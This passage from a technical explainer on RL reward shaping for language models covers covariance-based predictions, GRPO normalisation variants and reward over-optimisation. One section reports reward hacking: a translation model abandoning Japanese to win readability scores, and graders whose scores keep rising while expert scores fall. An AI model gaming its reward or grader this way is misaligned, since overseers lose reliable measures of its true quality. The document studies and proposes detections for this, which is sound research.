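In a hypothetical example, half of a model's outputs lack some behaviour and get a reward of 1. The other half show the behaviour. Of these, nine in ten get 0 and one in ten gets 5, so their average reward is 0.5. The covariance between the behaviour and the reward is 0.25 × (0.5 − 1) = −0.125, so the first-order formula predicts that training will make the behaviour less common. The exact formula gives the same prediction only when training is weak.

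| β | Average of exp(βr) without the behaviour | Average of exp(βr) with it | Outputs with the behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.06 | 49% |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 15.74 | 85% |

The effect changes sign near β = 0.3, because the few outputs with a reward of 5 dominate the average once the exponential is steep enough. Similarly, in the earlier case from Shapira and colleagues, a few highly rewarded corrections reversed the effect. This can happen even when the reward is perfectly linear, as with a single feature that has a weight of 1 and possible values of 0, 1 and 5.

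The largest term that the first-order law omits is

(β²/2) · Cov(g, (r − r̄)²)

where g is the behaviour and r̄ is the average reward for the prompt. The term is positive if outputs with the behaviour have rewards further from the average, in either direction. In this case the covariance is 0.5625, so the two terms together predict a change of −0.125β + 0.281β². At β = 0.1 this is almost exactly right. But it puts the reversal at β = 0.44, which is too late, and gives 66% at β = 1, because still higher terms also matter. For a linear reward, the second-order term depends on averages of products of three deviations, which Σ doesn't contain. They are all zero when the features and the behaviour follow a joint normal distribution, which is why βΣw is exact there.

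Best-of-N selection has the same problem. The selected output shows the behaviour if any of the N draws earns 5, or if all of them earn 0, so the probability is 1 − 0.95^N + 0.45^N. This falls to 23% at N = 4, then rises, passing 50% at N = 14.

A developer can look for the problem by checking how common the behaviour is among the highest-scoring outputs. Here it appears in 50% of all outputs but 100% of the top twentieth. The check requires enough samples, because a sample of 20 would include no output with a reward of 5 about 36% of the time.

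One tested remedy is to flatten high rewards, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues did with the log-sigmoid reward. In the invented case, with a reference reward of 1, this would lower the behaviour to 40% at β = 1, and the reversal would not come until β is about 3.2. This is an improvement only if 5 points is too high a reward for the rare outputs.

### Covariances change as the policy moves

For the exact KL-penalised policy, the rate at which a behaviour changes as β increases is always a covariance:

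d/dβ E_π_β[g] = Cov_π_β(g, r)

The covariance on the right is the one under the current policy, π_β, so the first-order law stays correct throughout training if developers keep updating the covariance. In the invented case, the covariance starts at −0.125, reaches zero at β = 0.16 and is +0.47 at β = 1. A developer who measured it again at β = 0.2 would see that the behaviour was becoming more common, though still below its original level.

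Covariances can also change sign without any rare outputs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60% of a model's answers have 100 words and are correct 20% of the time, 30% have 200 words and are correct 60% of the time, and 10% have 300 words and are correct 40% of the time. The reward is 1 point per 100 words.

| β | Correct answers | Covariance of correctness with reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | +0.090 |
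| 1 | 42% | +0.054 |
| 2 | 44% | −0.008 |
| 4 | 41% | −0.009 |

Training at first mostly replaces short answers with medium ones, which helps, but later it replaces medium answers with long ones, which does harm. The prediction from the original covariance would be 52% correct answers at β = 2. Lu and Jiang likewise point out that, in language models, an objective can improve early in training and get worse later, even if some policy would do well on all the objectives.

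A developer could predict all this before training by giving each base-policy output the weight exp(βr). But strong training puts most of the weight on a few outputs. In the case with rare high rewards, 1,000 base-policy samples at β = 1 would be equivalent to only about 77 samples from the trained model. A neural network can also start to produce answers that the original sample didn't contain. Fresh samples from the policy being trained avoid both problems, and reinforcement learning generates them anyway.

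The warning sign is a within-prompt covariance that shrinks towards zero. The simplest response would be to stop optimising at that point, which is about β = 1.8 in the example. Lu and Jiang instead tested changing the weights whenever the covariance in recent batches gets too low, with the mixed results described earlier.

### Dividing a summed reward by its spread

GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt. For each answer, it adds up the rewards, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*, which, rather than the raw reward, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the answer's probability.

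Within one group, this division keeps the relative weights of the features the same. But it gives each prompt its own optimisation strength, β/σ(x), where σ(x) is the spread of the summed reward. Averaged over prompts, the change in the features becomes approximately

β · E_x[Σ(x)w / σ(x)]

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) gives an example with two answers and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If one answer earns one reward and the other earns none, the totals are 1 and 0, and the advantages are +0.71 and −0.71. If one answer earns both rewards and the other earns none, the totals are 2 and 0, but the advantages are the same, so earning both rewards counts no more than earning one.

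The division can also cancel a weight altogether. Suppose every answer in a group is wrong, so only a reward for brevity varies. Reducing its weight from 1 to 0.1 makes both the differences in reward and the standard deviation ten times smaller, so the advantages don't change.

When rewards vary by different amounts, the one that varies most dominates. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, show that for large groups the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

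(σ_i² + Σ_{j≠i} Cov(R_i, R_j)) / (σ_i σ)

where σ_i is the standard deviation of reward i and σ is that of the total. The top line is row i of the feature covariance matrix times the weights, with every weight equal to 1. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98.

Both papers propose dividing each reward by its own spread before adding them. In the last example, both correlations become 0.71. In the two-answer example, when one answer is better on both rewards, the advantages are now ±1.41. GDPO also rescales the total across the whole batch to keep update sizes stable.

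Ichihara and colleagues tested this on English-to-Japanese translation, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. For Llama-3.2-3B, the table shows how often GPT-4o-mini judged each version's translations better than the original model's.

| Training method | Accuracy score | Readability score | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 36% |
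| GRPO without the division | 0.63 | 0.77 | 43% |
| Each reward divided separately | 0.66 | 0.69 | 69% |

With ordinary GRPO, the model eventually stopped using Japanese characters. In one example, it answered with a simplified English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability. Separate division also had the highest preference rate with the two other models tested on this task.

Leaving out the division does not reliably solve the problem. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to use software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The model produced the correct format 76% of the time with ordinary GRPO, 81% when each reward was divided separately, and never without any division. The division may help by strengthening the format reward on prompts where correctness hardly varies. Without it, the correctness reward may dominate on every prompt because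 its range is much wider.

Their mathematics experiments rewarded correct answers and answers of at most 4,000 tokens. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME, a set of competition problems.

| Training method | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Separate division | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, brevity rewarded only in correct answers | 53.3% | 29.2% |
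| Separate division, brevity rewarded only in correct answers | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Separate division reduced the loss of accuracy but did not remove it. Rewarding brevity only in correct answers had a larger effect. In the terms used here, this replaces the brevity feature with the product of correctness and brevity. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a difference of three percentage points is about one problem, though each figure averages 16 attempts per problem.

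Halving the weight on brevity hardly changed how often answers broke the length limit. Liu and colleagues attribute this to brevity being much easier to learn than correctness. The cancellation described above can't fully explain it, because it also happened with GDPO, which applies the weights after dividing.

Other groups have had mixed results. In *Two is better than one* (2026), accuracy stayed at its peak when each reward was divided separately, but gradually fell when the rewards were added before dividing. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes four runs with GDPO and variants of it, none of which beat the existing baseline. It attributes this to giving every reward an equal spread, which diluted the signal for correctness. Its recommendation is again to give the secondary rewards only when the answer is correct. *CorrGRPO* (2026) adjusts the division for correlations between the rewards.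 When combined with GDPO, this adjustment multiplies every advantage in a batch by the same number, which changes the size of the step but not the balance between features.

Developers can detect the problem by recording each reward's correlation with the final advantage. If one correlation is near 1 and the others are near 0, training is effectively using only that reward, whatever the nominal weights.

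### Scorers that fail on the outputs training finds

A score can be accurate on the base policy's answers and inaccurate on a trained model's. But an error in the score doesn't necessarily make true quality decline. Suppose a score equals true correctness plus an independent, normally distributed error with a quarter of the variance of correctness. Training then raises correctness by 0.8 for every unit it raises the score, however large β gets. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a constant error does no harm. Drawing on earlier work, it lists four possible patterns as selection gets stronger: true quality can keep improving, improve and then decline, decline immediately, or decline and then improve.

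Average acceptability can decline only if some outputs score too high and training can make them common. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), two ordinary outputs each appear 49% of the time under the base policy and have acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. A third appears 2% of the time and has an acceptability of 0.4, but a spurious part of the reward gives it the highest total. Reward and acceptability are positively correlated under the base policy, where average acceptability is 0.74, but the average eventually falls towards 0.4 as β grows.

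The classic measurements date from 2023. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As selection against the smaller models got stronger, the large model's score rose and then fell. For best-of-N, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the fitted curve in a form equivalent to

gain in true reward ≈ a√K − bK

where K is proportional to log N and stands in for the KL divergence from the base policy. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain would peak at K = 4 and disappear at K = 16.

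Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M, used to train the scorer. In their model, true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that the gain is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

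If pM rises from 1,000 to 300,000, the limit set by the data rises only from about 3.9σ to 5.2σ. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the base policy can't raise the limit and may lead to over-optimisation. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this form explained 97–99% of the variation. But the "true" reward came from another reward model with 70 billion parameters, so the results don't show where human judgements would start to get worse.

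Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, measured over-optimisation with a language model as the grader. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, with the same model as the grader and Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. The expert's scores rose at first, then fell within a few hundred steps while the grader's scores kept rising. At its best, this training achieved 8% of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores. For Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote plans for alignment experiments, the figure was 39%.

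For each prompt, Ye and Benton calculated the correlation between the grader's and the expert's advantages. A falling correlation is a useful warning, but the grader could still go wrong when the correlation looked reasonable. In some experiments, they also checked about 100 expert scores every 50 steps and stopped when the scores had clearly fallen. Stopping early matters because they found over-optimisation hard to reverse.

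The most successful remedy was to regularly collect the expert's written judgements on the model's latest outputs and fine-tune the grader on them. For stories, this achieved about 80% of the possible improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert judgements than direct training, and all of it with three times fewer. For experiment plans, it achieved all of the improvement with ten times fewer. Rewriting the grader's instructions achieved at most about 35% of the improvement, almost all of it from the first rewrite. Graders trained only on the expert's numerical scores failed sooner than those trained on its full explanations. The expert was a language model, and training on its scores for too long made the outputs repetitive, so these percentages don't measure what human readers would think.

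Retraining on fresh data doesn't solve the problem permanently. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes work in which repeatedly retraining the reward model slowed over-optimisation, but with smaller gains each round. It also reports that graders which reason before scoring do better on validation tests, but this advantage often shrinks or reverses once a model trains against them. Accuracy on held-out old outputs is therefore a poor guide to how a reward model will perform during training.

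### Hidden features that curve

Methods for finding features inside a network usually rely on the *linear representation hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, a network represents a concept as a direction in its activations, and the position along that direction shows how strongly the concept is present. Linear probes, sparse autoencoders and persona vectors are all ways to find such directions, and their successes are evidence that many concepts have them.

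Some concepts need more than one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months of the year in another. A circle suits questions such as which day comes two days after Saturday. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark found that several models represent numbers on a helix. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line of text along a curved path through several dimensions.

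A linear head can't assign arbitrary rewards to the points of a circle. Suppose a reward model's last hidden layer represents the seven days as evenly spaced points on a circle, and a developer wants to reward mentions of the weekend. The best direction points midway between Saturday and Sunday. For a circle of radius 1, the rewards are as follows.

| Days (invented example) | Reward |
|---|---|
| Saturday and Sunday | 0.90 |
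| Friday and Monday | 0.22 |
| Tuesday and Thursday | −0.62 |
| Wednesday | −1 |

Training on this reward would favour Friday over Wednesday, although the developer wanted to treat all working days alike. The reward is still an exact weighted sum of the two coordinates of the plane, but neither coordinate represents "weekend". If the network used more dimensions for the days, a linear head could make finer distinctions.

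To detect a curved feature, we can average the activations for each value of a property and check whether the averages lie on a straight line. If they don't, we can describe the feature with several coordinates instead of one. Engels and colleagues tested a circular description by moving the activations of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to a different point on the circle, which changed the models' answers to calendar questions. These experiments didn't train models on rewards, so it is still unclear how much curved features affect training. The formula βΣw doesn't require straight features inside the network if φ consists of properties measured on the outputs, such as word count. But curvature matters when a developer scores one of those properties using a single direction in the network's activations.
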